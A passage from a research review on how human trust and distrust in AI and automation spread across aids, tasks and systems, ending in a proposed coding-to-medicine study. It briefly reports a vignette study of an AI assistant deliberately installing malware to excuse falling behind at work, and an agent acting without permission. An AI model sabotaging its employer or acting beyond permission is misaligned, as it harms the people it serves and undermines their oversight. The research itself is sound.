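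Lopez and colleagues argue that people under pressure may see complete reliance on the automation as their only option, and so stop distinguishing between aids. This could explain why operators treat good and bad aids alike, but not why they trust the good ones less, since an operator who depends on every aid should accept more of the good aids' advice. Having little choice therefore predicts misuse of the bad aid better than it predicts a loss of trust in the good ones. Researchers could test this by running the same gauge task with two groups and letting only one group turn off individual aids and work without a time limit.

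Higher workload can also change how people use automated aids without changing what they think of them. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 military aviators who could use automation for four subtasks in a flight simulation. When workload was higher, the aviators were more likely to turn on automation after a prompt. Their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it, but a sample of 17 could be too small to detect a moderate link. The study suggests that researchers shouldn't infer trust contagion from behaviour alone when workload also differs, though it didn't test for contagion itself.

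Length of exposure fits the overall pattern better. Lopez and colleagues count only three studies that lasted several days: two plant experiments by Lee and Moray, and one study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000). All three found component-specific trust, as one would expect if operators start with a general impression and then learn about each aid. But in 2022 Lopez and colleagues described the effect of exposure as still untested.

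The smart-home result shows that long exposure isn't always necessary, at least if the comparison group would have rated the good rooms about the same at the end as at the start. If practice would have raised those ratings, then the four-voice group's ratings were pulled down, and the study fits the exposure explanation.

Exposure and expertise are easy to confuse. Fighter pilots know a lot about flying and equipment failures, but they had only six scenarios to learn about these particular drones. Plant operators were often students who knew nothing about pasteurisation at first but practised on the same simulation for hours. Lopez and colleagues point out that Foroughi and colleagues recruited military cadets, who may have been somewhat familiar with such systems. Yet the cadets did not watch the worst display more closely, so some familiarity may not be enough. Experimenters could separate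 expertise from exposure by testing pilots and students on the same drones in both the first hour and the tenth.

Researchers have most directly tested the explanation that the spread depends on how distinct the aids are, with mixed results. Different colours, wing shapes and names did not clearly reduce the spread, and the effect of different voices is unclear without the missing comparison group. These changes gave operators only a way to remember which aid was which. None of them made the aids do different jobs, as a pump and a valve do, which would give operators a reason to judge the aids separately.

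Distrust may also spread from one operator to another. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) examines how trust in autonomous systems spreads between people, and compares friends with strangers. Operators in a real control room may hear about a failure from a colleague before they see one themselves, so keeping the aids distinct on each operator's screen may not be enough to contain distrust.

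The most useful next test would be a multi-day version of the four-drone experiment in which one group uses four perfect drones throughout. If operators see the drones as moderately similar, pooling predicts that the loss of trust in each perfect drone will shrink from about ten points to one after ninety correct answers. If the loss stayed near ten points, lack of experience could not explain why the plant and cockpit studies disagree.

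## Experiments with AI systems that do several tasks

In most experiments so far, people supervised separate devices, such as gauges or drones. An AI assistant is usually one program that corrects grammar, plans trips, writes code and answers questions, so its tasks correspond to the separate devices in those experiments.

People may find it harder to judge an assistant's tasks separately than to judge four drones separately. The assistant has the same name, window and writing style for every task, so little on the screen distinguishes its functions. People also have better reasons to generalise from one task to another, because the same underlying model may produce all the answers.

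### One AI, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues tested this with 240 American adults, who each did three tasks in random order with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about images, with ten items per task. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on images.

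Before each task, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right. For each item, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and gave a new estimate.

Participants carried some of their belief from one task into the next. Those who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3.0 points higher. The figure was 4.3 points in a simpler model without a separate baseline for each participant.

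The researchers also measured how quickly beliefs changed within a task. Before the first item, they asked participants what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer, to find out how firmly each person held their starting belief. For example, someone who starts at 60 and would move to 65 after a right answer or 52.5 after a wrong one holds the belief as firmly as if they had already seen seven answers. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, then gives how much each later answer should change the belief. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have under the rule.

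Part of this slowness may be due to measurement error. The strictest analysis used 3,430 changes in belief, fewer than half of those possible, because many participants' answers to the hypothetical questions failed quality checks. Errors in the remaining answers would make people seem slower to update than they are.

If people do update this slowly, whatever they carry over into a new task will last longer. Suppose two people who hold their beliefs as firmly as in the example start a task 10 points apart and see the same ten answers. If they follow Bayes' rule, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. If they move only half as far, it shrinks to about 7.

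Beliefs also predicted behaviour. When participants' belief in the AI was 10 points higher, the odds that they let it answer were about 20% higher, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. At the same level of belief, people who were more confident in their own ability let the AI answer less often. This matches Lee and Moray's earlier account, in which operators weigh trust against self-confidence.

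### How much of the carry-over comes from experience

The 3.0-point figure doesn't prove that experience on one task changes beliefs about the next. Someone who is optimistic about AI will tend to give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of another, even if the first has no effect on the second. Stable optimism mattered in this sample, since each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. The carry-over barely changed when Biswas and colleagues controlled for AI literacy and how much people enjoy thinking, but they did not control for general trust in automation, the trait most likely to explain the correlation.

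The appendix has several other estimates, which differ widely.

| What predicts the starting belief on the next task | Change in starting belief for a 10-point increase |
|---|---|
| Belief at the end of the previous task | 3.0 |
| The same belief, in the simpler model | 4.3 |
| The same belief, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 (could be chance) |
| The AI's accuracy on the previous task, holding that belief constant | 0.2 (could be chance) |
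| The AI's accuracy on the previous task, without holding belief constant | 0.9 |

Comparing people only with themselves removes the effect of stable differences in optimism, and the carry-over then almost disappears. But this method tends to underestimate carry-over when each person moves between tasks only twice. Someone who starts the second task with an unusually high belief will probably also end it with a high one, which the model then uses to predict their starting belief in the third task. This creates a negative link that can hide a real positive one.

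The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because chance decided whether people had just used the AI on a task it did well or badly. The main text reports two estimates of how the AI's previous accuracy affected what people expected of it next. One shows no effect, but it controls for the belief people formed by watching the AI, which is the main way its accuracy could affect their expectations. The other shows a clear positive effect of 0.9 points and should be read as the causal estimate, because it does not control for that belief.

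On that estimate, people who had just seen the AI get 90% right started the next task with a belief in the AI 5.3 points higher (95% confidence interval about 2.6 to 8) than people who had just seen it get 30% right. That difference would change the chance that someone lets the AI answer by only about two percentage points.

The effect of belief itself is harder to estimate. Other figures in the appendix imply that people's belief in the AI was about 33 points higher at the end of the image task than at the end of the grammar task. If 5.3 of those points carried over to the start of the next task, the carryover was about 16%, roughly half the headline figure.

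The true effect could be larger, because the estimate combines the second and third tasks. People starting the same third task had all done the same two tasks before it and differed only in the order. If the first and second tasks influenced them equally, that order would make no difference, and the third task would show no effect of the AI's previous accuracy. The effect on the second task would then be about twice the reported average. An analysis of the second task alone would show whether this happened.

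The experiment also can't separate the effects of accuracy from those of the kind of task, because the AI was always worst at grammar and best at images. An AI may look less capable when it misjudges a simple sentence than when it misses a detail in a photograph. Biswas and colleagues argue that shuffling accuracy levels across participants would prevent them from tracking how beliefs pass between tasks. But each participant could still have experienced all three levels, with the AI worst at grammar for some people and worst at images for others.

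### How much a rational user would carry over

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would carry over nothing between unrelated tasks. That is correct only if an AI's accuracy on one task is uninformative about its accuracy on another. How much a user should carry over depends on how similar the user has reason to think the tasks are, as with pooling across separate aids.

Suppose an AI's accuracy on any task depends partly on its general ability and partly on its skill at that particular task. Under standard statistical assumptions, the share of a change in a user's estimate that should carry over from one task to another then equals the correlation between accuracy on the two tasks across the AI systems the user might meet. If that correlation is 0.3, a user who raises their estimate of an AI's accuracy on one task by 10 points should raise their estimate for the other by 3.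 A user who has noticed that systems good at one task tend to be good at others would have good reason to carry over at least some of what they learn.

Carrying trust over from one task to the next was unhelpful in this experiment. Each task had a different one of three fixed accuracy levels, so good performance on one task predicted worse performance on the others. After a task with 90% accuracy, the next could only have 30% or 60%. Participants couldn't know this at the start, but after two tasks they had seen that accuracy varied widely and had reason to carry over less trust to the third. Comparing carry-over from the first task to the second with carry-over from the second to the third would show whether they learned this.

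Other evidence suggests that people are slow to learn that an AI's abilities can vary between tasks. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), an experiment on how people judge themselves, other people and AI agents, found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also failed to form a full picture of each agent's strengths and weaknesses. This is better evidence of a mistake than the carry-over of trust between tasks alone, because participants' expectation should have weakened as they saw evidence against it.

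### Which tasks people treat as alike

The robot experiments by Soh and colleagues suggest that trust transfers mainly between tasks that people see as similar. Participants rated their trust in the robot both overall and on individual tasks. Their overall trust correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the one they had just watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks of another kind. A person's overall trust in a robot may therefore mostly reflect what they have just seen it do. If the same is true of AI assistants, a single trust rating could mislead researchers about how much a person trusts the assistant with tasks they haven't tried recently.

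Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed for tasks of a different kind, but their evidence is weaker. They measured the size of each change without its direction, so a one-point rise and a one-point fall both counted as one. Chance differences between a person's first and second ratings would therefore also produce an average change above zero. The study had no group that rated the tasks twice without seeing the robot do anything, which would have shown how much ratings vary by chance. The larger change for similar tasks is more convincing, because chance variation should affect both kinds of task about equally.

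In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), participants worked with a robot on a search task, then decided whether to trust it with mapping and firefighting. Mapping needed similar abilities to searching, while firefighting involved a similar attitude to risk. The results suggest that people's judgements of the robot's abilities and intentions carried over separately. Participants' overall trust ratings were not enough to predict their decisions.

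Concern about what an AI will do, rather than how well it will do it, may also explain why one study seems to contradict the carry-over result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, send emails and run commands on a user's computer. The tasks were finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. Trust fell most sharply for the email, to 3.10 out of 5, and the students strongly wanted the agent to ask before acting (4.65 out of 5). Trust did not fall as much for checking the assignment, although a mistake there could have done the student more harm.

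Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust for each task instead of for the whole agent. But the students disliked the agent acting without showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result a success. That objection is mainly about permission, and the experiment did not vary the agent's reliability. People can also trust an agent differently on each task and still carry some trust from one task to the next. To detect this carryover, the researchers would have needed to compare students whose agent had failed on an earlier task with students whose agent had succeeded.

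### From one AI to another

One AI's failure may also affect trust in unrelated AI systems. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied this in *One Bad Apple*, a survey experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Richardson and colleagues propose that the spread works through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly a person's belief in what they and an AI can achieve together. If so, people may avoid other algorithms partly because they have lost confidence in their own ability to work with them.

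In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) compared how people generalise from the failures of algorithms and humans, using 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, participants read that an algorithm or a human employee in one US state had miscalculated welfare benefits. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or employee in a different state was to make similar mistakes. In one study of 502 people, the average rating was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the human.

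The researchers argue that people generalise more about algorithms because they see algorithms as more alike. To test this, they told some participants that different contractors had trained each state's algorithm and that the algorithms had little in common. This lowered the expected likelihood of errors from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a human employee described in the same way. Unlike the colours and wing shapes in the drone experiments, training by different contractors gives people a reason to think the systems don't share a fault.

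That drop is stronger evidence of generalisation than the basic gap between algorithms and humans. The studies described here did not include a group that read no failure story, so people might already have expected more errors from algorithms. In some studies, Longoni and colleagues told participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong, but did not give separate figures for algorithms and humans. People could therefore still think that algorithms made most of the mistakes.

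In another study, the gap disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. The researchers interpret this to mean that human oversight stops people from generalising from the first algorithm to the second. But people may expect a human check to catch some errors, whatever they have read about the first algorithm.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied whether misconduct by one AI changes moral judgements of other AIs. In two experiments, with 720 and 684 people, some participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind at work, and others read about one that followed normal procedure. All participants then rated how likely the assistant and its group were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

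The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the misconduct, and how large the group's increase was relative to the individual's.

| Who misbehaved | Group that participants rated | Increase for the individual | Increase for the group | Group increase as a share of individual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| A human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
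| An AI assistant with a name | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| A human assistant with a name | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

In the first experiment, the difference between the group increases for chatbots and human assistants could be chance. In the second, one AI's misconduct clearly affected judgements of AIs in general, while one human's misconduct had no detectable effect on judgements of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, and that people have too little experience with AIs to hold stable views of them. If inexperience explains the result, another story about a dishonest person adds almost nothing to what people know about humans, but a story about a dishonest AI may be one of the first they have heard. The effect should then shrink as people gain experience with AIs, even if they still see AIs as alike.

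These results concern deliberate misconduct, such as an AI sabotaging its employer, which raises doubts about the AI's intentions rather than its ability to do arithmetic. They don't show that an honest mistake would have the same effect.

The loss of trust caused by a human's mistakes may spread less readily to an AI. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) examined how people judge a technician who works with AI support. Among 219 participants, the technician's errors lowered trust in the technician but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI or the team. With two groups of about 110, the study would usually detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect. In the airline survey, a pilot's mistake did lower trust in the aircraft's automation, but the story in that survey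 also involved a frightening descent.

Unlike the drone experiments, these studies did not ask people to supervise several AI agents with different error rates. Operators of such a team would find it harder to judge whether errors share a cause, because agents with different names and jobs may all run on the same model. An operator who treats them as separate individuals could underestimate how likely they are to make the same mistake.

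### Whether success spreads too

The studies by Longoni and colleagues and by Manoli and colleagues can show only whether distrust spreads, because participants read about failures or misconduct, never about an AI that did unusually well. Richardson and colleagues also focus on poor performance.

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues includes both good and bad performance, but their analysis doesn't separate the effects of the two. The 5.3-point difference could come from higher expectations after the image task, lower expectations after the grammar task, or both. Their data could show which, because a third of participants began with travel planning, and their first estimates show what people expect before they have seen the AI do anything. If people's first estimates for travel planning were higher than that after the image task, success had raised their trust, and if they were lower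 after the grammar task, failure had reduced it.

Soh and colleagues found that after a robot succeeds at a task, people's trust extends more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison uses only trust after the demonstration, and participants may already have expected the robot to manage the easier tasks.

The most direct evidence that success can raise trust too far comes from a study by Raux and Dreyfuss. The Marginal Revolution blog post *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes its abstract. In laboratory experiments, people judged an AI by how difficult its tasks would be for a human. They inferred too much from its successes on tasks that humans find hard and from its failures on tasks that humans find easy.

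This way of judging works well for people, since someone who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same kind. It can fail for an AI, which may solve a hard problem but not an easier one. A field experiment in the same study, with an AI that gave parenting advice, found that people could also draw strong conclusions about the AI's ability from answers that contained no useful information about it.

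Simply describing a task as easy may make people judge an AI system more harshly for getting it wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that Papenmeier and colleagues found people judged a predictive model less accurate when its errors were on tasks labelled "easy" than when they were on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible".

Two people could therefore form opposite opinions of the same AI, even if they saw it succeed equally often. One might see it solve several hard problems and fail at another, and conclude it can do almost anything. The other might see it get a simple question wrong and stop trusting it with harder ones that it would have got right.

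## What the findings predict about AI advice

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a program, runs it and finds that it works. A week later, they ask the assistant which treatment to choose, which housing policy to support or how to price a new product. If trust spreads between an AI's tasks, the working program could lead them to accept advice they cannot check.

AI systems now write working programs and prove theorems, and a computer can check both by running the program's tests or verifying each step of a formal proof. Many people see these results at work. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to.

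The argument that this record will create misplaced trust has four premises. The assistant answers every question under one name and in one voice. Users have watched it succeed at coding many times. They learn late or never whether its advice was right. Most have no training in supervising automation. If all four hold, users have reasons to extend their trust from code to advice and few chances to find out when that trust is misplaced.

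### One name and one voice

People seem to judge a single AI's abilities together. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, people estimated how many of 12 trivia questions an AI had answered correctly on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and two thirds then saw its actual score. After one round, people who worked with a weak AI lowered their estimates by similar amounts on all four topics, although their first estimates for mathematics and video games had been too low. Poor results on some topics apparently lowered people's expectations even for topics where the AI had done better than they thought.

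This finding supports the argument about advice only if it holds for treatment decisions as well as trivia, and for success as well as disappointment. The experiment also didn't vary the AI's name or manner, so it can't show that these caused the spread. *Human Learning about AI* (Raux and Dreyfuss, 2024) gives some evidence that presentation matters. In that study, people over-used an AI less when the researchers made it seem less humanlike.

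### A record of success

In the same study, people predicted ChatGPT's performance on mathematical tasks from how hard humans find those tasks, even though the two were unrelated. Their mistaken beliefs persisted even after they had seen many results. Someone who reasons this way and sees an AI prove a theorem may assume that it can easily answer a routine medical question. Seeing it make a silly mistake in a simple program could lead them to assume that it can't.

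*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a good record can make people accept a wrong answer. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so they controlled whether it was right on each of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

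The table shows how often students switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, they had been unsure of their own answer, and the AI argued for the correct answer about half the time. In the third, they had been very sure and their answer was right, so switching was always a mistake.

| Experiment | Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
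|---|---|---|---|
| 1, student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, student sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, student sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

In the third experiment, students who had seen the AI proved right four times gave up a correct answer 67% of the time. Students whose AI did just as well, but who never learned this, did so 38% of the time. Each group had at least 39 people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence that seeing an AI succeed can make people trust it too much.

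But greater trust in the AI may not explain the whole gap. The researchers had chosen two of the first four questions because the student had been confident but wrong on them. Students who got feedback therefore also learned that their own confidence was unreliable, which would make them more willing to defer to anyone.

A fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers, with feedback throughout. An adviser's past accuracy had a larger effect on whether people accepted its advice when the adviser was an AI. People accepted the AI's final answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

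But trust in the AI was high from the start, so success could raise it only a little. In the comparison that best matches the share of true and false answers, a perfect record raised agreement with the AI from 74% to 90%. With a broader baseline, the rise could have been due to chance. If people begin with this much trust, many will accept an AI's medical answers whether or not they have ever seen it write code.

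These experiments differ a lot from the case of code and medicine. The AI was told to be as persuasive as possible, its record covered four conversations, and all the questions were of the same general kind. The experiments show that a record can affect trust in the next answer, but they don't test whether the effect carries over to a different subject.

### Late feedback or none

The evidence on feedback requires less extrapolation. Without feedback, students in the second experiment followed an AI that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. They did have some sense of the difference, since on a seven-point scale they rated how often the AI had been wrong at 3.0 for the good one and 4.0 for the bad one.

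Users can partly replace feedback with their own knowledge. On the first question, which students had answered confidently, the AI persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. When students were unsure, it was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Someone asking about an unfamiliar drug is more like the unsure students.

People also report that answers to harder problems are harder to check. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the answer to a simple problem, compared with 59.1% for a complex one. The study had only about 22 participants and relied on their own assessments, which may overstate their ability.

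Jones and colleagues point out that real-world feedback is often delayed, as with dietary or financial advice, or hard to interpret, as when a business decision fails for several reasons at once. Some political questions never get a decisive answer. These problems apply more to policy and strategy than to medicine, because a government or company usually can't see what would have happened if it had chosen differently, while a doctor can at least compare many similar patients. A single patient can't make that comparison.

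### Untrained users and practised developers

Practised plant operators and fighter pilots showed no clear spread of distrust, but those studies couldn't establish that training prevents it. General knowledge of AI may not help much either. In the multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who scored one point higher on AI literacy started each task expecting the AI to be right about 2.3 percentage points more often.

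Software developers come closest to trained operators of AI assistants, and they see the code these tools write every day, yet their trust is low. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which summarises the survey of more than 49,000 developers, reports that trust fell as use rose. According to ADTmag, 47% of respondents used AI tools daily, but only 33% trusted their accuracy, while 46% distrusted it. The most common complaint was output that is "almost right". More experienced developers seem to be more distrustful, as The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of veteran developers "highly" distrusted the tools.

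This weakens the premise that users mainly see success. A developer who uses an assistant all day sees its failed attempts as well as the working programs, and could have little trust to carry into other fields. People who know about AI mathematics only from the news hear about the theorem an AI proved but seldom about its failed attempts, so they may have more trust to carry over than the people who use the tools most.

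Developers can use an AI assistant heavily and still distrust it, as they say they do. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticise researchers who treat accepting AI-generated code as the same thing as trusting it. Time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake also affect what people accept. A developer who expects an assistant to be right 70% of the time may still use it constantly if they can test its code in a minute. The same person should be much more reluctant to act on a medical answer they consider equally likely to be right, because they have no such test for it.

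The survey dates from 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at writing code, so developers may trust them more now. If they do, more trust could spread to other uses.

### A worked extrapolation

The numbers in this part are an extrapolation from experiments on other tasks. Nobody has measured them for medicine, policy or strategy.

Suppose two people finish the same coding task with the same assistant, and one believes it is right 95% of the time while the other believes 60%. Biswas and colleagues estimated that 30% to 43% of such a difference carries over when people start another task. These two people would then be 10.5 to 15 percentage points apart when they first ask the assistant for advice.

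Those estimates probably exaggerate the effect of experience, since some people are simply more optimistic about AI than others. The randomised comparison in the same experiment suggested a carry-over of about 16%, or 5.6 points here. The effect on behaviour would be even smaller. If the less trusting person had a 50% chance of accepting the assistant's answer, the more trusting one would have about a 52% to 57% chance. One coding session would therefore change few decisions. Months of successful coding might do more, but the experiment didn't test this because it gave people only ten items per task.

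How long the extra trust lasts depends on feedback. Under the pooling formula, a person starts as if they had already seen κ answers in the new field, with the success rate μ they know from elsewhere. Suppose a user has learned from code that μ is 0.95, κ is 10, and the assistant's advice in the new field is right 60% of the time. The next table shows the success rate the user expects after checking different numbers of answers.

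| Answers checked in the new field | Full carry-over from code | Partial carry-over | Full carry-over, slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.86 |
| 90 | 0.635 | 0.615 | 0.79 |

Full carry-over is an extreme case in which the user starts by assuming that the assistant's advice is as good as its code. The partial column is closer to the experiment. It assumes that this user would otherwise have expected 60%, and that 43% of the difference between 60% and 95% carries over. The last column assumes that people move only half as far as the formula prescribes. Biswas and colleagues found roughly this over ten answers, but extending it to ninety is a guess.

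A user who never learns whether the advice was right stays in the top row, with trust 15 to 35 points too high, however many questions they ask. After ten clear results, the excess from full or partial carry-over falls by half, but a slow learner still has about three quarters of it.

Few people would follow these smooth averages. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs didn't change after feedback. When people did change their answer, they moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. So after ten checked answers, some users might still expect the advice to be right 95% of the time, while others would have adjusted almost fully. The researchers caution that people may have changed their minds slightly without reporting it.

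The reanalysis uses a formula of the same form for learning within a task, and it sets the weight to 10 when a person's own answers gave no usable estimate. A κ of 10 is therefore a convenient assumption for code and medicine too. A user who sees the two fields as unrelated would have a much lower κ and learn faster.

Misleading feedback could be almost as bad as none. Suppose patients recover 90% of the time after good advice and 70% of the time after bad advice, because most would have recovered anyway. If the advice is good 60% of the time, 82% of patients recover. A user who first expects the assistant to be right 95% of the time, and who counts every recovery as a correct answer, would still expect it to be right 83% of the time after ninety cases.

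All of these errors depend on the gap between 95% and 60%. If the assistant were as good at medicine as at code, a user would be right to carry over all their trust, and one who started from scratch would be too suspicious.

For many questions about policy and strategy, it may not make sense to say that an assistant is right 60% of the time. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less. Housing policy, for example, involves choosing between the interests of tenants, owners and future residents. An assistant's success at coding may be some evidence that it can calculate the effects of a rent cap, but it is hardly evidence about whose interests should come first. A user with one overall level of trust in the assistant could easily accept both its calculations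 and its view of whose interests should come first.

### Different standards for different fields

People already rely on AI more in some fields than in others, which is the simplest reason to doubt this prediction. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), people relied more on AI answers about mathematics and abstract algebra than on answers about philosophy, world religion or law. When the AI expressed certainty, they relied on its mathematical answers nearly 7% more often than on its legal ones, a modest gap. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) uses the same human data and reports a gap of 3.1 points between mathematics and algebra, which is small enough to be due to chance.

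Some users also adjust their trust to how much the answer matters. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important questions in areas they knew nothing about. If most people followed that rule, they would be most careful with important answers they can't check.

Neither result rules out a spread of trust. Someone can trust legal answers 20 points less than mathematical ones and still trust them 10 points more than they did before watching the AI write code.

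People might resist AI more strongly in medicine, because some patients may want a human to take responsibility whatever the AI's record, but they don't object to AI in every medical role. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for blood clots. Participants rated the technician as more expert when an AI checked the scan automatically than when the technician worked without AI. After adding data from an earlier study of academic advising, the researchers found that a human expert's mistakes damaged trust about equally in both fields. However, these participants were judging a professional with AI support, and they might react differently to an AI that gave medical advice on its own.

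Pochampally and colleagues report that students in the OpenClaw study trusted the agent least with an email and most (3.95 out of 5) when it recommended one of three internships. Choosing an internship depends on personal preferences, so the students weren't reluctant to take AI advice on a matter of judgement. They may have felt safe because they could reject the recommendation. But that freedom gives little protection to people who can't tell whether advice is bad, and a patient who accepts bad advice may be unable to undo the treatment.

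To reconcile their results with evidence of carry-over, Pochampally and colleagues suggest that beliefs about an AI's competence may spread between tasks, while people decide separately for each task how much freedom to give it. A user could then insist on approving every email and still believe too readily that the assistant's medical answers are correct.

### Failure may spread more than success

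Most of the evidence on contagion concerns failure, and people seem to learn more from wrong answers than from right ones. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how an AI had answered one question and asked whether this changed how well they expected it to answer another. They collected nearly 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's expectations didn't change.

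The researchers then trained a model on these judgements to predict when expectations would change. On average, it predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a correct answer about a sitcom would barely change expectations about basic arithmetic. If people see coding and medicine as equally unrelated, an AI's success at coding should have little effect on their trust in its medical advice.

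But each participant saw only one answer before judging the next question. Getting working programs from an AI for a year might change beliefs that a single answer can't. The predictions also concern how often beliefs change, not how much, so a rare but large gain in trust could still matter.

One result in the same study supports the worry about strong AI systems. Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted expectations with the real answers of eight AI models. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% sure it will be right, but worst for a user who requires 99% confidence, though the gap was small (0.379, compared with 0.392 for the best model). A more capable model gets more questions right, but people may find its remaining mistakes harder to predict.

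Trust in one partner can also move in the opposite direction to another's performance, as when people in Ross's experiment rated a good human partner higher beside a poor one. Similarly, an AI assistant's excellent code might make its mediocre advice look worse, but only if users notice that the advice is mediocre. A strategy memo can read as fluently as a correct explanation of a program, so this contrast seems most likely when the user already knows the subject.

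An obvious mistake in a medical answer could also lower trust in the assistant's code, even if the code is reliable. The pooling formula suggests that this loss would usually be small. Suppose a user has checked 90 programs and found 95% of them correct, then learns that the assistant's medical advice is right only 60% of the time. With κ at 10, the user should expect a 91.5% chance that the assistant's next program is correct. The chance would be 95% if the medical advice had been as accurate as the code.

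According to the formula, trust moves mainly from fields with plenty of feedback to fields with little. Real users might react more strongly, especially if the mistake frightened them. In the *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* study, 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust after experiencing false AI answers, while 49% said their trust hadn't changed. A developer who abandons a good coding assistant over a bad medical answer loses useful help. If they keep using it, they can restore their trust by running more tests.

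### How to test the prediction

No published trial appears to have varied an AI's success at coding or mathematics and then measured whether people follow its advice on health, money or policy. The multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues is the closest, but it included neither coding nor advice of this kind. Its participants also learned the correct answer after every item, which rarely happens with advice on strategy.

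A direct test could randomly assign people to an assistant that gets 95% or 60% of coding tasks right, then have everyone ask it the same medical questions. The researchers would choose questions with answers that experts agree on, but tell only half of the participants whether the AI was right. Comparing these participants with a group that skipped the coding task would show whether success raises trust, failure lowers it, or both.

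Such a study would need roughly 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.6-point difference, if starting beliefs vary between people with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Detecting the corresponding change in behaviour, from 50% to about 52.4%, would require nearly 7,000 people per group if each person made only one choice, but fewer if each person answered many questions.

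Surveys and usage logs could follow people for longer than an experiment can. The most useful would record the same people's trust in AI for code and for health before and after they start using a coding assistant. Trust in AI health advice could still rise for other reasons, such as a better model or favourable news. To separate these explanations, researchers could give some participants a coding assistant with a different name from the assistant that answers their health questions. If the name matters, trust in the health advice should rise less in that group, even though the same model produces all the answers.
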